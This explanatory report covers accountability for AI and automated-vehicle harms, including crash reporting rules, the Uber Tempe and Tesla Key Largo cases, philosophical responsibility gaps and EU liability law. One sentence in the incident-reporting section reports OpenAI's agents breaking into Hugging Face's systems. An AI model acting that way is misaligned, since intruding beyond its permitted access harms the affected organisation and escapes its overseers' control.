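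Inquiries that a company commissions have built-in limits. Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but none of the regulators. It could not establish which video Cruise had shown the Department of Motor Vehicles. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included GM and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and could not guarantee that they were complete. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the most favourable light.

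Cruise paid three penalties totaling about $2.1 million. Fortune (2024) reported a $1.5 million civil penalty from NHTSA in September 2024. The criminal case brought a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, according to Claims Journal (2024). Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reports a $112,500 settlement with California's utilities regulator. These penalties were probably small compared with the business Cruise lost. It recalled the software in 950 cars, its chief executive resigned and GM eventually closed the company.

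According to the settlement with NHTSA, Cruise also reviewed its earlier crash reports and amended four of them to add necessary details about what the automated system had done. Anyone who had used those reports to study the causes of crashes had relied on incomplete accounts.

### Missing records in Level 2 cars

Cruise had a detailed log but disclosed it badly, whereas much of the data on the two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise in 2024 did not exist. Nearly all new US cars have an event data recorder, which stores basics such as speed and braking, but the NTSB found that no federal rule requires carmakers to record anything about partial automation. Investigators therefore depended mostly on data that Ford had chosen to keep.

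The San Antonio car did not save what its camera and radar detected, and the NTSB could not establish why. Ford suggested a loss of power, but police video shows the car's hazard lights flashing after the crash. A separate program that sends driving data to Ford had captured nothing from the last five and a half minutes before the crash. In Philadelphia the module worked, but it was designed to keep only two seconds of data from before the crash, too little to establish how the car ahead had been moving before it swerved away. Investigators needed Ford's help to read the data, and Ford needed a special tool from a supplier. Without Ford's help, neither the investigators nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on.

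Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks after it happened, and of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when NTSB investigators asked about it. Ford's cars sent the company data about BlueCruise use but did not report airbag deployments. The car in Philadelphia called the emergency services automatically, but the crash data it sent Ford did not indicate whether BlueCruise was active.

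European rules are stricter than US ones. According to the NTSB, all new passenger cars in the EU since July 2024 must record the state of their safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. NHTSA has extended the recording time for basic data in US cars from 5 to 20 seconds, but in 2025 it dropped a plan to consider adding data on automation.

### Who has to report, and when

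Under NHTSA's Standing General Order, in force since 2021, companies must report certain crashes of vehicles with automation. For a Level 2 car, the order applies if the system was on within 30 seconds of the crash and the crash had at least one of these results:

- somebody died or went to hospital
- the crash involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an airbag went off
- a vehicle needed towing.

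Since June 2025, carmakers have had five days to report any reportable crash. Before that, they had one day for crashes involving deaths, hospital cases or vulnerable road users, and five days for the rest. The deadline runs from when the company learns of the crash, so Ford could report weeks after a crash without missing it. Because carmakers don't have to report crashes they never learn about, they have little reason to look for them.

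The EU's AI Act sets duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including many in medical devices and critical infrastructure. These systems must log events automatically, and their providers must keep the logs for at least six months. Providers must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 days if it may have caused a death and 2 days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. They must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. This rule would help most with models that suppliers update often. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028.

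Reporting by the developers of the most advanced AI has gaps too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, and EU rules did not require an independent investigation, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026).

### Why more reports can mean better detection

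Suppose two carmakers' Level 2 cars drive the same distance in a year. Maker A's cars notify the company when an airbag goes off, while Maker B relies on customers to report it.

| | Maker A | Maker B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes that meet the reporting criteria | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Share the company learns of | 90 percent | 5 percent |
| Reports filed | 900 | 75 |

Maker B's cars crash 50 percent more often than Maker A's, but Maker A files twelve times as many reports. If Maker B reduces its crashes to 1,000 a year and installs automatic notification as good as Maker A's, its reports will rise twelvefold, from 75 to 900, even though its cars have become safer.

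The gap between Tesla's and Ford's report totals seems to come largely from how each company learns of crashes. Tesla filed about 85 percent of all Level 2 crash reports, and 83 percent of its reports came from data sent by the cars. Only two of Ford's 35 reports list such data as the source, and in one of those, according to the description, the driver told Ford about the crash. The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes.

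An independent list of crashes would help estimate the true total. If the police have records of 200 of Maker B's crashes, and 10 of them also appear among its 75 reports, the company seems to learn of about 5 percent of its crashes. That implies a true total of about 1,500 (75 / 0.05). The estimate is too low if serious crashes are more likely to reach both lists, as they probably are. It also depends on the police knowing whether the automation was on, which they often cannot find out without the carmaker's help.

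Voluntary databases of AI incidents have larger gaps. The Georgetown research centre CSET found only two organisations actively collecting incident reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. Engineers can use such reports to confirm that a kind of failure happens and to find examples to test against, but they cannot calculate a failure rate without knowing how much the systems are used in total. The databases also favour dramatic, visible harms that make the news, such as a robotaxi in a flooded road, and may never include a hospital tool that misses one bleed in 50.

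Databases also count different things. As of July 2025 there was no agreed definition of an AI incident, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). That paper counts near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, as incidents. A database that includes them will be much larger than one that doesn't, even if the systems the two cover are equally safe.

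### What aviation does differently

In *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Issues in Science and Technology), Aleksandar Bauranov contrasts the Cruise case with Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Agencies spent two years and an estimated $40 million searching the seabed for the wreck. They found that ice had disabled the speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and the pilots had then mistakenly held the aircraft in a stall. Airbus replaced the sensors on all its A330 and A340 aircraft, and airline pilots around the world had to train for high-altitude stalls.

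US robotaxi companies have no comparable duty to learn from each other. Eight months after the Cruise crash, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier and pushed it along while trying to pull over, scraping five parked vehicles. Bauranov sees this as the same failure, because the car moved after a collision when it should have stayed still. He wants NHTSA to have the power to order every operator to test for a dangerous behaviour once one company's cars have shown it. Each company would choose its own fix but would have to prove that it works. This approach suits AI components because a regulator can describe what a car must not do without understanding the model inside.

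Aviation also collects reports of near misses. Since 1976, pilots and controllers have been able to report them confidentially to a system run by NASA, which does not regulate aviation, so they can admit a mistake without fear of retribution. Robotaxi companies have no equivalent. The Standing General Order covers only crashes, so it would not have picked up Waymo's school-bus fault, which caused no known collisions. A remote assistant who had given a car a wrong answer, or an engineer worried about a new release, could use a system like NASA's. But reporting would be voluntary, so a rise in the number of reports would be as ambiguous as a rise in Maker B's reports.

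Bauranov credits industry-wide learning for aviation's safety record, which includes 10 of the past 15 years without a passenger death on a US airline. Better engines, navigation and air traffic control surely contributed too, and he does not separate their effects. He also expects driverless car crashes to be quicker to investigate than aircraft crashes, because the cars keep detailed logs that investigators can replay. The Cruise case only partly supports this, since the full video was ready within five hours of the crash but NHTSA did not get a written account of the dragging for a month. Aviation's more useful lesson for robotaxis may be to have an independent body that can obtain the log directly.

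### Standard recorders and replay

Establishing why a Level 2 car crashed first requires a log. The NTSB (2026) has asked NHTSA to require new cars with partial automation to notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes and to record whether the system was available and switched on, what alerts it gave and any faults in it. The NTSB had asked for similar records in 2017, without success.

These records would show who or what was in control, and police could read them without weeks of help from the carmaker if NHTSA also required a standard format. They would be less useful for explaining why a car did not brake, because a silent failure does not register as a fault. In Philadelphia, the most informative entry was the system's low confidence in the stopped car it had detected, but the NTSB's minimum list does not include confidence scores or what the sensors detected. A recorder for AI components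 should store both, along with the software version.

An investigator can go further by replaying the recorded sensor data through the same software and changing one thing at a time. For the Cruise crash, this could mean correcting the map label and checking whether the car still tries to pull over, then restoring the label and correcting the woman's position. If each change alone keeps the car still, both errors were necessary for the dragging. The test works only if the company has kept the exact model, map and settings from that night. Replay is much harder when the model runs on a supplier's servers, because the supplier may change or withdraw it. Detailed recordings also raise privacy concerns, because the cameras film drivers and passers-by.

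Replay is least reliable for determining whether the car could have avoided the crash, which is the question people ask most often afterwards. If the Cruise car had braked when the Nissan hit the woman, its cameras would have recorded different images from that moment on, so the stored data after that point would no longer apply. The investigator has to simulate the rest, including where the woman would have landed and how the car's sensors would have registered her.

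## Who can fairly be blamed when an AI system causes harm?

Investigators can find out why an AI system hurt somebody without showing that anyone deserves blame. A wrong map label helped set the Cruise car moving with a woman underneath it, but the person who drew the map may have taken reasonable care. Blaming someone means judging that they did wrong and have no good excuse. Legal liability follows different rules, and a company may have to compensate people for harm that was nobody's fault.

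### What blame requires

A person can usually be fairly blamed for harm only if they had some control over what happened, knew or could have found out that harm was likely, and had a duty to prevent it. A technician who wedges a relief valve shut, knowing that the tank could burst, meets all three conditions.

AI can leave people without the control, knowledge or clear duties that fair blame requires. The driver of a Level 2 car can always brake, but a driver who needs 2.72 seconds to respond has no control over an error that becomes visible one second before the crash. An engineer who improves the way a factory resizes its photographs has no reason to expect that the change will make the defect detector miss far more defects. Duties become unclear when several organisations share a system. The supplier of a hospital tool may assume that the hospital will test it on local patients, while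 the hospital assumes that the supplier already has.

People can also be to blame for something they could not control at the time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a drunk driver, who is in no state to avoid a crash but chose to drink knowing they would drive. Philosophers call this *tracing*, because it follows responsibility back to an earlier choice. Much of the argument about AI is over whether anyone at an earlier stage knew enough to be blamed in this way.

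### The argument for a responsibility gap

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described much of the problem before modern machine learning. *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) identifies four barriers to holding people accountable for harm involving computers:

- **Many hands.** So many people contribute to a system that no single person seems to have caused the harm.
- **Bugs.** Developers treat faults as a natural hazard of software, and so as an excuse.
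- **The computer as scapegoat.** People blame the machine and stop looking for a person.
- **Ownership without liability.** Companies claim the rights to their software but disclaim responsibility for the damage it does.

All four are habits or arrangements that people could change. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, made a stronger claim, that learning machines create a gap which existing ideas of responsibility cannot close. The argument runs roughly as follows:

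1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough knowledge of its behaviour and control over it.
2. A learning machine changes through experience, so its makers cannot predict what it will do in a particular situation.
3. Its operators often cannot supervise it either, because it has more information than they do or acts too fast.
4. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, nobody has enough control.
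5. It would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for those actions.

In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns an office building's traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias thinks society cannot simply give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same jobs.

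The second premise fits this lift better than many of today's AI components, which stop learning before release. But even when a model no longer changes, its makers cannot predict its answer to every unfamiliar input, though they can often estimate its error rate. Matthias dismisses such statistics, arguing that knowing 97 percent of lifts run close to their best does not guarantee that any particular lift will.

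This is the weakest step in the argument. A manufacturer who expects three lifts in 100 to perform badly cannot predict which passengers will suffer, but knows enough to decide whether to sell the lifts and what backup to provide. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without a proper warning, which leaves room for blame even when nobody could have predicted the particular failure.

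### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that participants in the debate have treated several problems as one. They distinguish four forms of responsibility, each of which AI can weaken in a different way.

| Form of responsibility | What it asks of people | How AI can open a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | To accept blame for wrongdoing that they have no excuse for | A car crashes in a way that nobody involved could individually have predicted or prevented |
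| Moral accountability | To explain their reasons and actions to others | A doctor cannot tell a patient what a diagnosis was based on |
| Public accountability | To explain official decisions to the public | An agency relies on software from a private company that will not disclose how it works |
| Active responsibility | To prevent harm and promote shared values in advance | Engineers or managers look only at the technical benefits |

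Matthias's argument is about culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that AI makes the culpability gap worse, but point out that large bureaucracies and companies had this gap long before machines could learn. They worry that people who can reliably escape blame will take less care, and that frustrated victims may look for a scapegoat.

Closing one gap in responsibility can leave the others open. Better explanations of a model might help a doctor talk to a patient. They help less with culpability if only a few experts can produce them, months after a crash, because the driver still could not have predicted what the car would do. Compensating victims without proof of fault may do little to make a rich company more careful.

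### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats debating weapons that select their own targets began to call for "meaningful human control", though they agreed less readily on what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to turn it into requirements that engineers could design for. They argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, since somebody who presses a button whenever a light comes on may have no idea what the button does. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

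The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts in its environment. A classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background fails this condition, even if all its answers so far have been right, because it would call a husky standing in snow a wolf. For a self-driving car, the relevant reasons include traffic laws, so it should take care around pedestrians even if its passenger is in a hurry.

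The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

The same person has to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. They all mean well, but none of them has both kinds of understanding, which leaves a responsibility gap. The same could easily happen between the supplier of a hospital tool and the radiologists who use it. Closing the gap would then require training the radiologists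 as well as changing the software.

Applying both conditions still requires difficult judgements about whose reasons count and how reliably the system must respond to them. This kind of control does not make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both conditions, and is clearly to blame.

### Does the gap exist, and does it matter?

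Some critics deny that there is a responsibility gap, while others accept that there is one but doubt that it is a serious problem, according to the survey *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a gap, and that a gap is not necessarily bad.

One way to deny the responsibility gap is to hold people responsible for the decision to deploy. Someone who releases a machine knowing that it is unpredictable has accepted the risk, and can answer for the result even without foreseeing the details. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree more than one might expect. They write that a car company's manager can be culpable for putting a vehicle on public roads when the company knew that it could not sufficiently predict the vehicle's behaviour.

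Another way is to assign responsibility by role. Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders can be responsible for what autonomous weapons do because they are in command, much as they can be for the actions of their troops. Daniel Tigard points out that responsibility takes several forms, so we can still demand answers or impose consequences even where blame seems out of place. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Peter Königs argues that the pessimists bear the burden of proof and have not made clear when such gaps arise or why we should worry about them.

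Simpson and Müller compare AI with bridges, which occasionally collapse even though everyone involved took reasonable precautions. They argue that nobody is culpable in such cases, and that society accepts this as long as the risk is as low as technically feasible and does not fall unfairly on particular people. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers have established standards of care for bridges but are still debating them for AI. They also object to letting technical experts decide how much risk is acceptable, since those experts may sincerely believe they did all anyone could expect.

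The critics are right that an unpredictable machine does not make its owners blameless. But accepting a risk is not enough for blame, or we would have to blame every surgeon whose patient dies in a well-judged operation. Blame depends on whether the risk was reasonable and what precautions people took. Similarly, if a company names a "responsible person" for each AI system, blaming that person is fair only if they have the knowledge, time and authority to prevent harm.

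### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system. A single operator, employed by Uber, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over when necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the car and the operator did.

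The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a vehicle, and later a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane when she was walking into the car's path. The designers had not included crossing away from a crosswalk among the goals the software could assign to a pedestrian.

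The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, to avoid braking violently at false alarms, and it gave the operator no warning during that second. After that second, the system could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits. Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and began to plan a gentle slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

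By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the car was about 22 metres from her when it detected the emergency, and at full braking it could have stopped in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her if it had braked immediately, but much more slowly.

The operator's personal phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking towards where she had put it. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash. The average takeover time in experiments falls within that range, so an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or at least reduced its force.

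### What Uber had chosen

Several of Uber's decisions removed protection that might have saved Herzberg. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its own system was driving because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its braking system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results came from the manufacturer and assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre's track test also found that the standard car avoided a dummy or slowed a great deal.

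About five months before the crash, Uber went from two employees in each car to one. A new tablet had made it easier to record unusual events, and using one person per car let the company run more cars. But the second person had also kept watch and reminded the first to pay attention.

Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Their checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. It had 254 operators in Tempe alone, so managers had good reason to suspect that others were also using phones. The division running the tests had no dedicated safety manager.

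The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with automation complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

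### Who faced prosecution

In March 2019, a county prosecutor in Arizona announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that, as of November, prosecutors in the county where Herzberg died had not decided whether to charge the operator. They charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

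Uber may still be morally to blame even though prosecutors decided not to charge it. A criminal case needs a specific offence and strong proof, and it is often hard to attribute a crime to a company when many people made the relevant decisions. The operator's guilty plea established her legal guilt, but it does not show that she deserved most of the blame.

### Was there a gap in Tempe?

The operator meets the three conditions for blame. She could have braked, she had completed at least three weeks of training, and watching the road was her main duty. In her favour, the NTSB concludes that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and she had driven the route 73 times under automation. That makes a lapse of attention easier to excuse, but it is a weaker excuse for streaming a show while driving.

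Uber also had enough knowledge and control to answer for the risk. Its operators regularly saw people crossing away from crosswalks, and its training used motorised dummies to prepare them for it. Uber had also turned off one safeguard and reduced another. Nobody there could have predicted the exact sequence of labels that the software would give Herzberg, which is the kind of ignorance Matthias had in mind. On these facts, though, the critics have the stronger argument, because Uber knew about the hazard and did not need to predict the labels.

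The harder problem is Nissenbaum's "many hands". The NTSB attributes the decisions to switch off Volvo's braking and remove the second operator to the company, and does not name the people who made them. An engineer may have switched off the braking believing that an alert operator was the backup, while a manager removed the second operator believing that the software was good enough. If so, each decision could look defensible by itself, even though together they created an unreasonable risk. It is then fair to blame Uber as an organisation, even if nobody can say how much blame any one employee deserves.

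The two conditions for meaningful human control help show where Uber went wrong. The system failed at tracking because it did not reliably respond to a person in the road. Tracing is less clear, because the operator knew that people would hold her responsible but could not tell that the car had begun to hold back its brakes. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the legal process took too narrow a view of control. They argue that Uber, which chose to test an unfinished system on public roads, and Arizona, which allowed the tests in order to attract technology companies, also bear some moral culpability.

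### The moral crumple zone

A *moral crumple zone* is a person who is blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish adapted the term from car design, where a crumple zone is the part that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The person who takes the blame protects the technology and the reputation of the company behind it. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, in which public attention focused on the operators and pilots.

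The concept only partly fits the Tempe crash, because the operator had real control for several seconds and gave it up by breaking a rule she knew. An operator who was watching the road and reacted half a second too late would be a much clearer example. The remote assistant who wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals could also become an example, if people blamed the assistant and ignored the software that had needed human help.

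In Tempe, the employee with the least power over the car's design, the staffing and the supervision was the only one to face criminal charges. A person can deserve some blame and still receive too much of it. The prosecution could also give the impression that the problem was one careless employee, even though the next operator would have worked alone in the same car, with a camera whose footage nobody was watching.

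### How people divide the blame

Experiments suggest that the public tends to blame the human in such cases, though the results conflict. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a backup who could step in, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver erred, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When a human and a machine both erred, as in Tempe, they blamed the machine less. The researchers warned that juries might therefore put too little pressure on manufacturers to fix faulty automation.

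Beckers and colleagues (2022) tested whether people blame drivers less because taking over from automation is hard. Their participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but still put most of the blame on the driver. This is close to what Elish describes.

Liu and Du found a bias in the other direction in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation*. People judged the automation in a shared-control car and its creators more harshly than the human for causing an equivalent crash. This is hard to reconcile with Awad and colleagues' finding that people judged humans and machines similarly when only one made an error, though it does not contradict their main finding, which concerned crashes where both made errors. Negative feelings about crashes caused by machines explained part of the effect, so the results may depend on the wording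 of the story and on how familiar participants are with automated cars.

All these studies asked people to react to short descriptions. Jurors hear evidence for days, including evidence about the company's decisions, and might divide the blame differently. The experiments also measure what people think, which does not prove that they are right. If most people would blame a driver who had no time to react, that is a reason to protect such drivers from unfair blame.

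### Explaining and repairing without blame

After an accident, a family may want not only someone to blame but also an explanation and for someone to put things right as far as possible. Neither of these requires anyone to prove fault first. If a hospital's tool misses a bleed that no reasonable check would have caught, the hospital can still tell the family what went wrong, re-read similar scans and report the failure to the supplier. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Uber and Arizona's authorities owed Herzberg's relatives and the public an explanation of their choices.

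Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) go further for opaque AI in health care. They accept that it creates responsibility gaps, and propose that the people and organisations involved voluntarily take on some moral responsibility for harm they are not strictly to blame for. This would give patients somebody to turn to. But it could go wrong if a hospital relied on its junior doctors to volunteer, since they might feel unable to refuse and would then become moral crumple zones.

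Repair includes fixing the system. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it kept Volvo's emergency braking on, no longer made its own software hold back in an emergency, and put two employees in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor when the person driving looked away for several seconds. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 began braking more than four seconds before the actual moment of impact and avoided the collision. None of these changes depended on the outcome of the criminal case, which took almost five more years. They do not prove that Uber had been negligent, since people learn from accidents.

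The search for blame can make an accident harder to explain, because people who fear punishment have a reason to say less. The operator told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records showed she had not. US law partly separates blame from explanation by barring NTSB reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. This may make companies more willing to cooperate with investigators, but it also means that a victim's family cannot rely on the report to win compensation.

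## Who is legally liable, and who pays?

When a family sues a company after an accident, the company often holds most of the evidence. What the family must prove depends on the kind of claim. The main kinds are negligence, strict product liability and contract, and the details vary between countries and US states.

In a *negligence* claim, the injured person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. If a hospital's scanning tool misses a bleed, the patient might argue that the supplier tested it on too few scans. The evidence is in the supplier's training records and test results. Even with those, an expert may be unable to show that more testing would have found this failure.

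Under *strict product liability*, a manufacturer has to pay if its product was defective and the defect caused the harm, however careful the manufacturer was. A relief valve that sticks shut is plainly defective, but a detector that misses 3 percent of obstacles is harder to judge, because a single miss may fall within the error rate its maker expected. The injured person has to argue that 3 percent is too many or that a better design was available, which usually takes an expert with access to the model.

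Contract law enforces promises. A factory can sue the supplier of its inspection system if the system misses more cracks than the contract allows, and it doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. But a pedestrian has no contract with the maker of the car that hits them, and an AI supplier may promise its customers very little about accuracy.

### The Key Largo crash

Benavides v. Tesla produced the first federal jury verdict in the US over a fatal Autopilot crash. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the Tahoe.

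McGee told police that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) if he had been watching. At 62 mph, a car covers that distance in 11 seconds. He was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control.

Judge Beth Bloom dismissed claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation before the trial, as Fortune (2025) reported. The jury heard claims that Tesla had designed the car defectively and failed to warn drivers properly. The plaintiffs said the design lacked three things:

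- a limit on the roads where drivers could use Autopilot
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

They also had evidence that McGee had been inattentive before. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he had 23 Autopilot "strikeouts" (temporary lockouts for ignoring the system's warnings) in three months, including one on the day of the crash.

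In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It valued the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Tesla's share was $19.47 million and $23.1 million. The jury added $200 million in *punitive damages*, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate for a loss, bringing Tesla's total to $242.57 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

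### The arguments over the verdict

In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, Insurance Journal reported. Tesla appealed, and the federal appeals court had not ruled by early December 2026.

In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argues that McGee alone caused the crash, that the car met or exceeded industry standards, and that no car in the world in 2019 could have prevented it. Florida law does judge a design by the state of the art when the product was made. The argument is strongest against the claim about braking, since McGee had his foot on the accelerator and the Tahoe was off the road.

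It works less well against the other two claims. Since 2017, General Motors had sold a system that worked only on mapped motorways and monitored the driver with a camera, so both features existed, although few cars had them. Tesla replies that the plaintiffs' experts never named a 2019 car with all three features, and that nothing would have changed McGee's behaviour. The plaintiffs answer that he relied on Autopilot to slow or stop for obstacles. If so, he might have kept his eyes on the road if Autopilot had been unavailable there, but nobody can test this, because people also drop phones in ordinary cars.

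The two sides also disagree about warnings. McGee accepted that the owner's manual said Autopilot was mainly for dry, straight roads such as motorways. Bloom thought that the warnings were more like instructions and that McGee might have had trouble reading them, according to *Benavides v. Tesla*, a news report critical of Bloom's ruling.

Tesla says that evidence about its handling of crash data unfairly turned the jury against it, and that Bloom had earlier rejected a claim of bad faith. That complaint became weaker in October 2025, when she sanctioned the company for "willful" violations after an independent researcher recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*).

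The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of liability. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, points out that strict liability requires no fault, while Florida allows punitive damages only for conduct comparable to manslaughter. In 2025, a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case that Tesla calls materially identical. But before the trial, Bloom had found that a reasonable jury could conclude that Tesla had acted in "reckless disregard of human life" to develop its product and maximise profit.

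The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla and want the court to throw out the judgment or at least apply Florida's cap, which limits the punitive award to three times the compensation. Tesla argues that the US Constitution limits the punitive award to the amount of the compensation. If the compensation stays the same, the possible results are as follows.

| Result of the appeal | Compensation | Punitive damages | Tesla pays |
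|---|---|---|---|
| The judgment stands | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| The court applies Florida's cap | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| The court limits punitive damages to the compensation | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| The court removes punitive damages | $42.6 million | None | $42.6 million |
| Tesla wins on liability | None | None | Nothing |

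### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a directive from 1985. It covers products that companies place on the market after December 8, 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved that date one day earlier than first published. Member states had until December 9 to pass the national laws that put the directive into effect, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Products already on the market stay under the old rules, so courts will apply both sets for years.

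Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for defects in the software.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, including use by a machine operator who loses concentration. Warnings alone cannot make a defective product safe. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. Whatever philosophers conclude about Matthias's learning lift, its manufacturer could not avoid paying an injured passenger by arguing that the lift had changed its own settings.

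The injured person still has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once they present enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present technical evidence in an understandable form.

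A court must presume that the product was defective if any of these is true:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during normal use.

Under the second item, the EU's AI rules, including those on logs and human oversight, could play a role in compensation claims. The third will seldom help with a silent failure, such as an unmarked CT scan, because it requires an obvious malfunction. The directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes.

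A different presumption will probably matter more for AI. If technical complexity makes the defect or its link to the harm excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure, the injured person only has to show that it is likely. They do not have to explain how the AI system works. The company can contest all of these presumptions. The directive does not define "likely", so courts in different countries may require different levels of proof.

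### Updates and defences

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it had put the product on the market. The new directive keeps this defence, except for software and updates within the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer is also liable if a missing update made the product unsafe, unless the manufacturer had supplied the update and the owner failed to install it.

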